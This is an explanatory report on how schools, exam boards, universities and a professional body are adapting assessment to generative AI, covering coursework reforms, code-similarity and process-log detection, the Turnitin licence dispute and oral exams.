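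Ofqual's figures exclude cases that ended without a penalty or were still open in mid-November 2025. JCQ's reporting rule excludes many more, because a school that catches a student before she signs the declaration that the work is her own does not have to tell the exam board. A school that reads drafts carefully may therefore report fewer cases than a careless one whose problems are found at moderation. The total could have fallen because of less cheating, better prevention or more undetected AI work.

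### England reconsiders long essays

The fall did not reassure Ofqual. In March 2026 Bauckham wrote to the boards asking for stronger measures (*Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham*, 2026). Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) asked head teachers to find out which of their courses included coursework and to brief staff on JCQ's rules. Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that by July Bauckham was preparing to promise "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications.

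On 18 November Bauckham went further, announcing in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that the regulator would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects. His main reason was that nobody could reliably establish who had written long, unsupervised essays. In his article the same day, he also cited the burden on teachers, who have to look for signs of AI in everything they mark and then decide whether a suspicion justifies reporting one of their own students.

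The boards have defended coursework in general. JCQ values it because it lets students show skills that exams cannot assess. Ofqual partly agrees. Bauckham told the boards that not all coursework is inherently vulnerable, and Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment advice note* explains that the risk depends on how a board designs and runs an assessment. The dispute is therefore mostly about long essays that students write at home.

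Ofqual has not yet published its plans for these four subjects. One possibility is to keep the research but move the writing into school. JCQ already has rules for formally supervised sessions, in which students normally have only their preparatory notes, cannot go online or use their own devices, and leave all their work in secure storage. This would prevent students from using a chatbot while they write, but they could still bring in notes written by one. The student in the criminology case copied out such notes during a supervised assessment. Teachers could inspect the notes or restrict their length, but a student could still memorise a chatbot's argument. Given the results of the NCFE study, training teachers to spot AI is not an easy substitute for supervision.

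GCSEs are changing on a separate timetable. Ofqual's *Part 2* (2026), a consultation that opened on 30 November, covers the first subjects to be reformed, which schools will teach in their new form from September 2029. Ofqual proposes to assess English literature, geography, maths, the sciences, computing and a new natural history course entirely by exam. Art and design would remain entirely coursework, but the boards would mark one of its components themselves. English language would keep a separate assessment of speaking.

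Several of these GCSEs already rely wholly on exams, and Ofqual does not give AI as the reason for its choices, so the proposals should not be read as a mass removal of coursework because of AI. Ofqual (2026) also wants to cut the total exam time for a typical student by two and a half to three hours. The proposals show how a regulator can test practical skills without coursework. Computing students would take a compulsory on-screen test, and a fifth of the marks in natural history would go to exam questions on fieldwork skills. The fieldwork questions can show that a student understands how to carry out fieldwork, but they give only indirect evidence that she can do it.

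### ACCA ends most remote exams

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body based in Britain with students around the world, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. Students sat them at home while an invigilator watched online. Unlike school coursework, these exams were supervised, but the invigilator saw only what the student's equipment showed.

In November 2025 ACCA told students that remote exams would largely stop. It ended sales of remote places for on-demand exams on 4 November and moved fixed-session exams into centres from March 2026, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025) called the change a "shock move". Helen Brand, the chief executive, said that safeguards could no longer keep pace with sophisticated cheating,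 particularly with AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

ACCA controls the room at a test centre, but candidates can still try to bring in a device. Ofqual has the same concern about school exam halls. In his November letter, Bauckham asked the boards how they would deal with AI-enabled wearable technology and told them to have staff trained to spot it by summer 2027.

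ACCA made an exception that lets students in countries without an ACCA exam centre still sit the exams remotely. Otherwise, some of them would have had to travel abroad or give up the qualification. ACCA therefore awards these students the same qualification through exams it considers too insecure for students elsewhere.

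## Programming coursework, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots also write the programs that computing students submit as coursework. A beginner's exercise, such as adding up the prices in a shopping basket, has only a few sensible solutions, so honest students often submit very similar programs. Software usually does much of the marking by running each program on test inputs and checking the output, and a chatbot's program can pass as easily as a student's. Students may also ask why they should avoid a tool they will use at work. *Silent on Code?* (Ho, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that most software developers already use AI coding tools or plan to.

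Passing a programming assignment's tests was weak evidence of understanding even before ChatGPT. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed struggled to explain them. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a graduate assignment that stayed the same for five terms before ChatGPT and five after. Final programs grew longer after ChatGPT, and students changed more code between attempts but gained fewer marks from each one.

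### How similarity tools compare programs

Computing departments have long used code-similarity tools to find students who copied from each other. MOSS, developed at Stanford, is one of the best known. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) and *PasteTrace* (2025) describe how it works:

1. It converts each program into tokens, which record the kind of each element rather than its exact wording. The lines "total = total + price" and "sum = sum + cost" both become name, equals, name, plus, name. Comments and spacing disappear.
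2. It turns short runs of tokens into numbers and keeps a selection of them as the program's fingerprint.
3. It compares the fingerprints of every pair of submissions and gives each pair a similarity score.

Other tools include JPlag, which looks for the longest matching stretches of tokens, and Dolos, which uses syntax trees that map how a program's statements fit inside one another. According to *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), using syntax trees makes Dolos better at detecting copied code that has been changed in complex ways.

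All three tools need a second program for comparison. A chatbot can write a different program for each student, so a generated program may not match any other in the class. On a very short exercise, two generated programs might well match, but so might two that students wrote themselves.

### Detecting AI-written code

Code also contains little that an AI detector can use. A short program has few words and a fixed grammar, and *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) argues that such a program lacks many of the nuances a detector could use in prose. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which existing detectors were right only about half the time.

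Many instructors check for chatbot use by looking for language features they have not taught. Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed 13 computing instructors in the United States, one of whom allowed only features covered in class. On the first assignment, about half the class lost marks for using a function the instructor had not taught. The rule also penalises students who learned the function from a book, and it misses those who remove untaught features from a chatbot's program.

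Racovan and colleagues built a system called Argus that examines how students write their programs as well as the finished code. Students in their C programming course at Purdue University in Indiana work on a university server, which saves a copy each time they test their code. Argus gives a student a higher score for:

- using features that the course has not taught and the task does not need
- finishing unusually quickly for the length of the assignment
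- adding at least 30 new lines at a rate of 15 or more a minute, which suggests pasting

Staff then review the highest-scoring students. In spring 2026, three reviewers spent about eight hours each and flagged 267 of 584 students, or 46%. They gave students the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also ran MOSS, which found two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years. Many students who might once have copied from a classmate had probably turned to AI.

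The flagged students averaged 61.9% in supervised written exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Scores generally fell as the number of flagged assignments rose.

| Assignments flagged | Average exam score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| 1 | 69.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% |
| 8 or more | 54.4% |

This pattern is consistent with students learning less when AI does their homework, but it could also arise if weaker students are more likely to use AI. The researchers compared exam scores with signs of AI use, not with homework marks, so the results do not show how much homework marks overstated what students could do.

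Argus gave very low scores to work from 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT, which suggests that it raises few false alarms. The average score rose from 4.2 in 2025 to 11.9 in 2026. Argus's developers chose its warning signs by testing the leading AI models in 2026, so it may miss code written by older models, which could explain part of the rise.

Argus has a clear advantage over a text detector because staff can show a student that, for example, 40 lines appeared in her file within two minutes, and she can explain that she wrote them in another editor. However, a student who slowly retypes a chatbot's program would leave no sudden burst of new lines.

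### What university rules say about code

University rules offer little help with programming coursework. Ho and colleagues examined public guidance on generative AI from 13 Canadian polytechnics and 14 research universities in October 2026. Eight polytechnics and four universities prohibit students from using AI unless the instructor allows it. Twelve of the 27 institutions mention code, but almost always as one item in a list of things AI can produce. None names an AI coding assistant (a tool that suggests code inside a code editor) or gives substantive advice on crediting generated code or assessing programming.

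Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system, classified the documents. When it repeated the work for eight institutions, 88% of its answers matched the first round, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. The study also left out departmental rules, where advice on programming is most likely to appear.

The lack of advice matters because a coding assistant can offer an answer before the student asks for one. One instructor interviewed by Gu and colleagues has to tell students to switch off the AI in Google Colab, an online editor, because it suggests the answer as they type. *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) found that none of the instructors interviewed had a course policy distinguishing chatbots from AI built into everyday software. Only 26% of the instructors surveyed said institutional policies or constraints had helped them integrate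 AI.

Ho and colleagues suggest wording that computing courses could adapt. One example lets students use AI to complete and explain code in practical classes but not to generate whole solutions to graded assignments. Another has students mark AI-assisted code with a comment naming the tool.

In *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (Mak, Clear and colleagues, 2025), an international working group of 12 computing educators found that 21 university policies varied widely in tone, from statements of values to rules and penalties. The group also cites a study of 100 leading American universities, none of which banned AI outright. Fifty-seven left the decision to instructors, and 27 of those prohibited AI by default.

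### Supervised programming tests

Gu and colleagues interviewed 13 instructors, nine of whom now use paper exams. One had found students using ChatGPT on their laptops during quizzes, even though teaching assistants were watching. Paper exams prevent this, but students cannot run their programs to find mistakes. Another said students need to practise on paper during the term, and that there had been no time to redesign the course around this.

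Some courses have also begun requiring students to pass the exams in order to pass the course. One instructor had students who scored 10% on a test and 100% on assignments, and now fails anyone who averages below 50% across the exams. This resembles the hurdle that TEQSA recommends.

Supervised computer-based tests let students type their code, and software can mark it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2026 workshop of about 70 computing educators, some of whom use supervised laptops or testing centres where students book their own slots. One instructor who runs four 50-minute exams this way saw scores fall by five points between terms and suspected that students were doing their assignments with AI. That drop was in a single course, and the workshop collected no data on whether computer-based tests measure programming skill better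 than paper ones.

### Asking students about their own code

Another approach is to let students use AI and then check that they understand what they submit. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Utah State University tried this in autumn 2025 with 96 students in a first programming course. After every weekly assignment, each student had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant or the instructor. The student described the problem and the solution in plain English with the code hidden, then explained the code and ran the program on test cases. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment grade.

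The researchers compared two supervised exams with identical exams from 2023 and 2024, when the course banned AI. Average scores differed by less than 2.5 points, and no difference was statistically significant. Based on the published figures, a fall of more than about three points is unlikely. The share of characters that students pasted rather than typed rose from 61% in 2024 to 68%, and students spent about as long on their assignments as before.

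These results suggest that students could use more AI without doing worse in the exams, but the course also changed its teaching, with students watching lectures at home and doing exercises in class. Some students had probably used AI during the ban, so the study compared more AI use with less, rather than with none. The exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, which do not show whether students could write a program unaided.

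Most students liked the interviews, and 65% said the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. However, 31 of 92 complained that some assistants marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others. One interview lasted about 80 minutes.

Bar-Ilan University in Israel used an AI examiner to question 247 students in an operating systems course about their own code. Students could use AI to write their programs. Each then spent up to 16 minutes in a recorded room, typing answers to three questions about specific lines, with topics such as error handling in the code that created four child processes. Two other AI systems graded the work, one scoring the code and the other the answers, for at most US$1.37 per sitting.

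Almost all the programs did very well in automated tests. Sarne and colleagues also found no measurable correlation between the quality of a student's code and how well the student answered questions about it (−0.07). Scores on the questions did rise with students' grade averages (a correlation of 0.42). This is direct evidence that the quality of a program is a poor measure of what its author understands, though nobody has checked the AI's grades against those of human examiners. Students with high grade averages may also just be better at writing clear answers.

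Written quizzes are a simpler option. In *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era*, Chung (2026) describes letting students at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan use AI for assignments, then giving them closed-book quizzes on the code they submitted. Reported AI use did not correlate significantly with quiz scores. But with only 14 students, a correlation had to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

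Because students can rehearse an explanation of code they could not have written, workshop participants recommended asking them to change the code on the spot. In the shopping-basket program, an examiner might ask for a discount on the most expensive item. Some cases are still hard to judge. One participant described a student who had clearly used AI to write a program but could answer every question about it. The participant felt that the grade should be lower but could not say why. Others replied that it depended on whether the course had allowed AI.

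### Teaching with AI from the start

Utah State kept the aims of a traditional first course, but others have changed them. *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) describes CS1-LLM, an introductory course that teaches students to program with AI from the start. Its final exam included questions from an earlier international study, so the researchers could compare about 535 students with those on other introductory courses. According to Fowles and colleagues, the students traced and explained code as well as those on traditional courses. However, the groups came from different institutions, and the questions, like Utah State's exams, did not ask students to write programs.

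More ambitious projects can give students false confidence. One workshop participant gave 700 students in a systems programming course an open-ended project and graded their written explanations and videos instead of the code. More students then failed the in-person tests. The instructor thought they had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning" rather than cheated.

### What a first course should certify

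The educators at the workshop disagreed about whether beginners still need to learn to write code unaided. Those who thought they do compared a programmer who reviews AI code to a music critic, who needs to know some music theory. They also argued that experts who have AI write their code still step in to make technical choices, such as which code library to use.

Their opponents replied that current models can test both libraries and choose between them within minutes. They thought courses should spend the time on deciding what a program should do, then reading and testing what AI produces. Some doubted that even reading code would remain useful. One participant had designed a course on reading code, but six months later spent a week having one AI model write programs and another review them, with no human reading the result.

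Another argument for learning to read code, however good the models are, is that a program must settle details that English leaves ambiguous. A request to discount "the most expensive item" does not specify what happens if two items cost the same, but the program has to do something. Someone who cannot read the code may not find out what it does until a customer complains.

This argument supports teaching students to read and test code, but not necessarily to write it. The case for teaching them to write code depends on whether people can learn to judge code without writing it first, which none of these studies tested directly. On Purdue's midterm exams, which required students to write code, the heaviest apparent users of AI did worst, but students had not been randomly assigned to use or avoid AI.

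Courses that stop certifying that students can write code unaided will still need some supervision. When one workshop participant asked students for transcripts of their own evaluations of AI output, the students had AI produce the evaluations too. Several participants preferred to keep AI out of introductory assessments and allow it in more advanced courses, once students can check what it produces. Allowing it earlier can leave students without basic skills. An instructor interviewed by Gu and colleagues already sees some students reach later courses unable to assign a value to a variable, get stuck, and end up cheating more.

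## Take-home work with drafts, records and permitted AI, 2023 to 2026

Many lecturers still want to set work that students write at home. In early 2023 they often tried to protect it by setting questions that ChatGPT could not answer.

### Questions meant to defeat a chatbot

The first version of ChatGPT was trained on text up to September 2021 and could not search the web or open files. Lecturers were therefore often advised to set questions that the chatbot presumably lacked the information to answer. A history lecturer, for example, could ask about the names on a local war memorial, last week's seminar or the student's own family.

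Later chatbots can use most of the material that earlier ones couldn't get. A student can now photograph a memorial, upload the seminar notes and have the chatbot search for the rest. Personal questions have a different weakness, because a chatbot can invent a great-grandfather's war record and a lecturer has no decent way to check it.

At the July 2026 workshop for computing educators, one participant said that AI-resistant programming assignments were no longer possible. The facilitator thought they were possible but would last "perhaps a semester". Akbar and colleagues describe a project that one instructor designed after noticing that models handled two linked problems badly. Students therefore had to break the work into parts before handing any of it to AI. The project seems to have taught them well, and two teams continued it the following semester for no credit. But the next model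 may not have the same weakness. Participants pointed out that some questions seem AI-proof only because the student does not know how to put them to a chatbot.

One participant proposed judging a task by whether students benefit from attempting it, regardless of what models can do. The war memorial question may pass this test, because a student who visits the memorial and looks up the names will learn something, even though her essay is no longer evidence that she went.

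### What a writing log shows

Another approach is to ask students for evidence of how they produced their work. Lecturers have long collected plans and first drafts, which let them give feedback early. However, a chatbot can write a rough plan and a clumsy draft as easily as a polished essay, so some universities have tried software that records students as they write.

Grammarly Authorship appeared as a trial feature in Google Docs in October 2024. It sorts text into typed, pasted and AI-generated passages and can replay the whole writing process. Grammarly says millions of students have chosen to use it. Turnitin sells a similar product, Clarity, as a paid addition to its marking software. THE Journal's *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails* (2025) lists what instructors can see, including pasted text, typing patterns, writing time and earlier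 drafts. Instructors can also switch on an AI assistant for students. Clarity can only track work that students do in its own online editor, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity*.

Suppose two students each submit a history essay on the causes of a war, along with a log of their writing. One log shows six hours of typing over nine days, with paragraphs moved and deleted and one quotation pasted in. The other shows 1,800 words appearing at once, followed by twenty minutes of small changes.

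Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested how well software can use writing logs to tell how a text was produced. They used recordings of 1,447 sessions in which paid writers composed stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an older language model. They had no public recordings of people pasting in a whole essay, so they simulated 400. The largest burst of new text was typically 1,477 characters long in simulated sessions, compared with 167 in real sessions where writers accepted at least three AI suggestions and 242 where they accepted fewer. A program that also considered pauses and deletions identified almost all the simulated sessions and misclassified only one real session.

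The result is strong partly because the researchers defined the behaviour that the program had to find. A simpler rule, flagging any burst of more than 511 characters, flagged 97% of the simulated cases and 1.7% of the real sessions. If 20 students in 1,000 pasted a whole essay, that rule would correctly flag about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 17 others.

### Why a log is not proof

The errors could be more common in coursework, because students do not always write in the editor that keeps the log. Davalos and Zhang warn that dictating, working offline, drafting in another program or pasting in a lecturer's template can look like pasting from a chatbot. Mills, in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, found that Authorship wrongly marked dictated text as pasted. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of process data, but predicts the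 largest gains in supervised or computer-based tests that keep detailed logs.

A log also cannot show where a typed sentence came from. Someone copying text from another screen tends to type straight through with few revisions, and Davalos and Zhang cite a 2024 study that separated copied essays from composed ones with 99% accuracy. But they accept that people can forge timing. They also found it hard to distinguish writers who used AI suggestions throughout from those who barely used them. A student who takes her whole argument from a chatbot one sentence at a time could therefore leave a log that looks ordinary.

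This matters less if the lecturer uses the log to check what a student has declared. *Humanly* (2026), which introduces another writing platform, defines authentic writing as work whose history matches the writer's claims about who wrote what, with which tools and under what rules. A log can contradict a student's claim that she typed everything herself, but it cannot confirm that the ideas were hers.

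Davalos and Zhang would let staff start a conversation because of a flag, but never base a finding of misconduct on a flag alone. They want universities to tell students beforehand what the software records, show them the same timeline that staff see, and measure the software's errors for different groups, such as second-language writers, before using it.

A log may be most useful to a wrongly accused student. For the autistic student whose complaint the OIA upheld, a dated record of each revision would have been stronger evidence than notes. But if panels come to expect such records, a student who writes by hand or in a program that doesn't keep them may look guilty without one.

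### How students feel about recording

Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed students on an introductory programming course in the United States that banned AI and required Provena, a tool that logs keystrokes. Price designed the tool. Of 158 students, 73 gave usable answers:

| Students who agreed | Share |
|---|---|
| They would be happy to keep using the tool | 70% |
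| It made grading fairer | 67% |
| It deterred them from getting unauthorised help | 51% |
| It deterred other students | 37% |
| It might misread their normal habits as suspicious | 50% |
| They felt pressure from being recorded | 22% |
| It made them less willing to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

These answers measure opinion rather than honesty, and 60% of students still thought classmates used unauthorised help at least fairly often. Instructors did not use the logs to accuse anyone that semester, so students never saw the tool catch anyone cheating. Many did not know what it recorded. Some thought it only counted keystrokes, while others feared that a correct first attempt would look suspicious. Tran and colleagues suggest telling students that the tool treats messy, exploratory work as normal, without explaining exactly how it identifies suspicious cases.

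Accepting the recording does not settle the privacy objection, because a log preserves sentences that a student decided nobody should read. TechRadar's *Can Grammarly's AI bloodhound sniff out text written by ChatGPT?* points out that students may want to keep their false starts to themselves and may not have a choice. Mills supports tracking because it makes stressed students less tempted to use AI at the last minute, but she admits in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* that she does not love asking for it.

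How much choice students have depends on the course. When the University of Florida (2025) tried Grammarly Authorship, it put a privacy notice in the syllabus, made the tool voluntary and gave no marks for using it. On the Provena course, 10% of each homework grade depended on whether the tool had collected a log. Universities could also record less, since software could calculate Davalos and Zhang's measures from only the timing and size of changes, without storing what the student wrote.

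### Southampton leaves Turnitin

Students also have reason to ask what a company may do with the work it stores. Several universities reconsidered Turnitin over this question in 2026, although the dispute concerned submitted essays rather than writing logs.

Turnitin planned to introduce a new user licence on 14 July. The licence would have let the company use student work for "improving or developing AI tools", according to *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays* (Dickinson, 2026). British sector bodies intervened on 13 July, and Turnitin paused the change for 60 days. On 23 July, *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026) told University of Sussex staff that the company had ruled out any change during the 2026-27 academic year.

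Despite the delay, Southampton announced in August that it would not renew its Turnitin contract beyond that academic year, because Turnitin still intended to return to the proposal. Courses starting from 14 September were not to use the software, according to the University of Southampton's *Turnitin* (2026). Dickinson reports that departments moved to SafeAssign, a text-matching tool built into the university's course platform.

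Turnitin denied using student work to train Clarity's AI assistant, but said it might use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Outside the European Union, Turnitin's existing licence lets it use papers to improve its services. The company later said it had never used student or staff data to develop generative AI and had no plans to use essays for this. Dickinson, a students' union officer at York, replied that the proposed terms covered AI tools in general and that a statement about current plans is not a contractual guarantee.

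Training a detector on real student essays should make it less likely to misjudge student writing, but that benefit does not amount to consent. As Dickinson argues, students cannot freely refuse when a department requires them to submit through Turnitin. Removing their names protects their privacy but does not settle who may copy their work.

Turnitin now says it will redraft the licence with UCISA, a British association for university IT staff, and make no changes before September 2027. Other universities are leaving anyway. In November, University College London said it would phase out Turnitin's submission and marking tool this academic year because of the proposed terms, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). The University of Westminster is also dropping Turnitin, but says this is because running two submission systems confused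 students.

Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London told Times Higher Education that watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a chatbot's choice of words, might give universities another way to detect AI misuse. He said the AI company Anthropic had recently announced that it was adding a watermark. A watermark would show that a model had produced some of the text, but not whether the student had pasted in an AI-written essay or accepted help that the lecturer allowed.

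### Grading judgement instead of prose

Other lecturers let students use AI and grade what they do with it. For example, the history lecturer could hand out a 1,000-word chatbot essay on the causes of a war and ask students to check it, replace its weakest sources and write a commentary, using any tools they like. She might mark their work as follows.

| Criterion | Marks | Could AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
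| Finds false claims, bad references and missing evidence | 25 | Largely, by checking the essay against sources online |
| Chooses two better sources and justifies them | 25 | Yes, if it can search for and read them |
| Identifies the most overstated cause and answers the best objection | 30 | Yes, though the argument may be bland |
| Explains how the student's own view changed | 20 | Yes, by inventing a change of mind |

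A student could therefore earn most of the 100 marks without exercising much judgement. Programming students have already had AI write such evaluations. Current models also make few mistakes on introductory topics, so some educators at the workshop suggested asking AI for flawed work. Students could still ask another chatbot to find the flaws.

Clearer criteria do not solve the problem, because students can paste them into the chatbot along with the question. One workshop participant suggested keeping some criteria secret, but that would also leave honest students guessing what the lecturer wanted. It would be better to have students annotate a printed AI essay under supervision in the classroom. Their marks for finding errors and answering objections would then be much better evidence of their own ability, and the take-home commentary would prepare them for the exercise.

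The recordings that Davalos and Zhang studied suggest that the skill is worth teaching. Writers kept 93% of the characters that AI inserted, while programmers kept only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact. Unlike faulty code, a weak sentence produces no error message. The writers may have been careful, since they chose short suggestions and usually paused before continuing. A lecturer could still ask students to justify some of the sentences they kept.

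Evidence on what students learn from such assignments is mostly anecdotal. In the 700-student programming project described earlier, the instructor eventually looked at the code and found that it plainly did not meet the specification. Some participants in Akbar's workshop reported that projects were strong while scores on written tests of the basics were falling, but the workshop collected no data. The UMass Amherst comparison measured exam scores, but it was too small to settle the question.

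Workshop participants generally found process records useful for helping students think about their work but too unreliable for grading. They had asked students for AI transcripts, reflections and accounts of testing, and one used a rubric that gave each part roughly a third of the credit. Some students declared no AI use to avoid writing out the details. One educator asked for reflections on video to make them harder to fake, but another had found students using AI to write the scripts.

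### AI agents in online courses

AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on a computer for their user, can now complete activities in online courses, so a finished activity is weak evidence that the student took part. Workshop participants worried that agents could also produce a convincing account of how a student had worked.

Some universities, including Sydney, are requiring online students to take some assessments in person. Workshop participants described sending final exams for international classes to physical centres in each country. Other universities use remote proctoring, in which software flags parts of a recording for staff to review. Participants said this had increased reviewing work and that privacy law prevents such recording in some places. They also suggested giving distance students many small deadlines with a saved version history, but had not tried this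 themselves.

Companies now offer writing logs inside course platforms. Grammarly Authorship, for example, works within Canvas and can automatically send its report with an assignment, according to St. John's University's *What is Grammarly Authorship LTI in Canvas?*. UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity* reports that the university tried Clarity for two terms in 2026 but has not yet published its findings. These logs can show when text was entered, but not who or what was operating the computer.

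### Madrid's university-wide plan

The Technical University of Madrid (UPM) is trying to make permitted AI use work across the whole university. *Beyond Detection* (Díaz, Linio and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-part framework covering teaching, AI literacy, governance, technology, ethics and law, and cost and sustainability. Each course is to specify where AI is forbidden, allowed with disclosure or required. Staff are moving from memory-based exams towards projects, case studies, portfolios and oral defences, and must decide which skills students should not delegate to AI.

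The team first reviewed 91 university policies, 75 of them American. Of these, 42 allowed AI under certain conditions and 14 included a total ban. Only 13 covered data protection, and only three mentioned checking AI output for accuracy, the skill that an assignment like the history commentary depends on.

When students may use AI, those who can pay for a better model have an advantage, but UPM concluded that it could not afford premium subscriptions for everyone. It currently provides Microsoft and Google tools through institutional agreements, and plans to run smaller models on its own computers for sensitive data and tasks whose costs must be predictable.

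UPM is still introducing the framework and has not reported its effects on learning, workload or cost. Its rules for each task are as hard to enforce at home as any permission scale, and students can use a chatbot to help fill a portfolio. The plan's oral defences are the part most likely to show whether students understand the work they submit.

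## Oral assessment, 2023 to 2026

In oral defences like those in Madrid's plan, students answer questions they have not seen. The defences also take a lot of staff time, and the mark can depend on who asks the questions and how easily the student talks.

### Three uses of an oral

In an oral exam, students receive a separate grade for their spoken answers. A history lecturer might ask every student to compare two explanations for a war, whether or not they have written about it. In a short defence, students answer questions about work they have handed in, such as why an essay gives so much weight to the alliance system. The interviews about code described earlier are also defences of this kind. Universities also interview students they suspect of cheating.

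The misconduct interview raises questions of fairness that the oral exam and the routine defence do not. A suspected student has to answer questions that her classmates don't, and a poor answer may help to prove an offence rather than just lose her marks.

The university may also not know how well honest students do in such an interview. Suppose it interviews 100 suspects, half of whom wrote their own essays, and 70% of the cheats answer badly. If 10% of the honest students also answer badly, they account for 5 of the 40 poor performances. If nerves and forgetting raise that 10% to 30%, they account for 15 of 50. A department that holds a defence with every student at least knows how well a typical student answers.

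A routine oral defence can turn into a misconduct interview if the examiner starts to doubt that the student wrote the work. Sarne and colleagues accounted for this when they designed an AI examiner at Bar-Ilan University. It graded understanding and reported any doubts about authorship to staff separately, so that a nervous student would not be mistaken for one who had not written the work.

### How a structured oral works

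An examiner who asks whatever comes to mind may give one student a harder exam than the next. The University of Guelph in Canada warns staff about this, and about bias and subjective grading. A structured oral settles as much as possible beforehand. For the history essay, it might work like this:

1. The lecturer writes a bank of questions of similar difficulty, with hints for students who get stuck. She draws each student's questions at random, so that early candidates cannot tell later ones what to expect.
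2. She writes a rubric that describes the answer needed for each mark, and gives it to students in advance.
3. The examiner asks the set question and then follows up, for example by asking what evidence would change the student's conclusion.
4. The examiner records the conversation and marks it straight away.
5. A second examiner marks a sample of the recordings, including all the fails, without seeing the first mark.

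Engineering lecturers at the University of California San Diego have used several of these elements. *Can Oral Exams Increase Student Performance and Motivation?* (Delson, Baghdadchi and colleagues, 2022) describes oral exams in which students first explained how they had solved a question on a written test they had just taken, then tackled an extension of it. The lecturer wrote one set of questions and hints for all students. A student who had made a mistake on paper could still earn full marks by correcting it aloud.

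Examiners in a circuits course at the same university used a three-point rubric that students had seen beforehand. They gave three points for a good understanding, two for an explanation with some mistakes and one when the student was less familiar with the subject (Baghdadchi, Schurgers and colleagues, *Using Oral Assessments to Improve Student Learning Gains*, 2024). With so few levels, examiners have less to disagree about, but they cannot distinguish good students from excellent ones.

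Follow-up questions are the hardest part to standardise. They expose a memorised answer, but they also make every exam slightly different.

### What 300 orals cost

If 300 students each have a 20-minute oral, one examiner needs 100 hours. Two examiners in the room need 200 hours between them.

| Who takes the oral | Examiner-hours |
|---|---|
| All 300 students, two examiners | 200 |
| All 300, one examiner, with a second marking 10% of recordings | 110 |
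| All 300, one examiner | 100 |
| The 26% who failed an earlier test, one examiner | 26 |
| A random 10%, one examiner | 10 |

These figures leave out booking, late arrivals and writing up marks. Sarne and colleagues cite a programming course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute orals each, which took about 180 staff hours. The orals alone would have taken about 105 hours, so each one needed roughly three and a half minutes of other work. At that rate, 300 orals would need another 18 hours.

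Marking 300 essays at 20 minutes each also takes 100 hours. Replacing an essay with an oral may therefore take little extra time, while adding a defence to an essay can double the work. An instructor wrote in Inside Higher Ed that a written exam took less than 30 minutes to grade, but that students' requests for extra marks then took up a disproportionate amount of time. Oral exams helped because the instructor could grade each student immediately.

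Lecturers can mark essays at any hour but have to hold oral exams when students are available. Jason Linn, who teaches history at California Polytechnic State University, gave 71 oral exams in 12 days. At that pace, examining 300 students would take about 50 days. Linn enjoyed the conversations and credits AI with unintentionally leading him to them.

Sampling requires far fewer oral defences and may still deter cheating. If a lecturer picks 10% of students at random for each assignment, a student who submits 20 assignments has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of having to defend at least one during the degree. But on any one assignment, 270 of the 300 grades still depend on the essay alone.

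### Do students learn more?

The University of California San Diego ran the largest project described here. Over three years, seven lecturers added oral exams to 46 engineering classes with 4,020 students (Qi, Sandoval and colleagues, *Implementing Oral Exams in Engineering Classes to Positively Impact Students’ Learning*, 2024). The project as a whole had no control group. About a third of students answered an end-of-term survey. Of those, 72% said the orals had increased their understanding, but only 29% said they had changed how they studied. Students who liked the orals may have been more likely to reply.

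UC San Diego's *Oral Exams Improve Engineering Student Performance, Motivation* presented the project's best-known finding, a 14% rise in written test scores, as evidence that oral exams improved students' understanding. The figure comes from one class of 37 students, of whom Delson and colleagues could include 34 in their analysis.

| After the first written test | Students | First test | Second test |
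|---|---|---|---|
| No oral | 13 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| Oral with the teaching assistant | 10 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| Oral with the lecturer | 11 | 72.2 | 82.3 |

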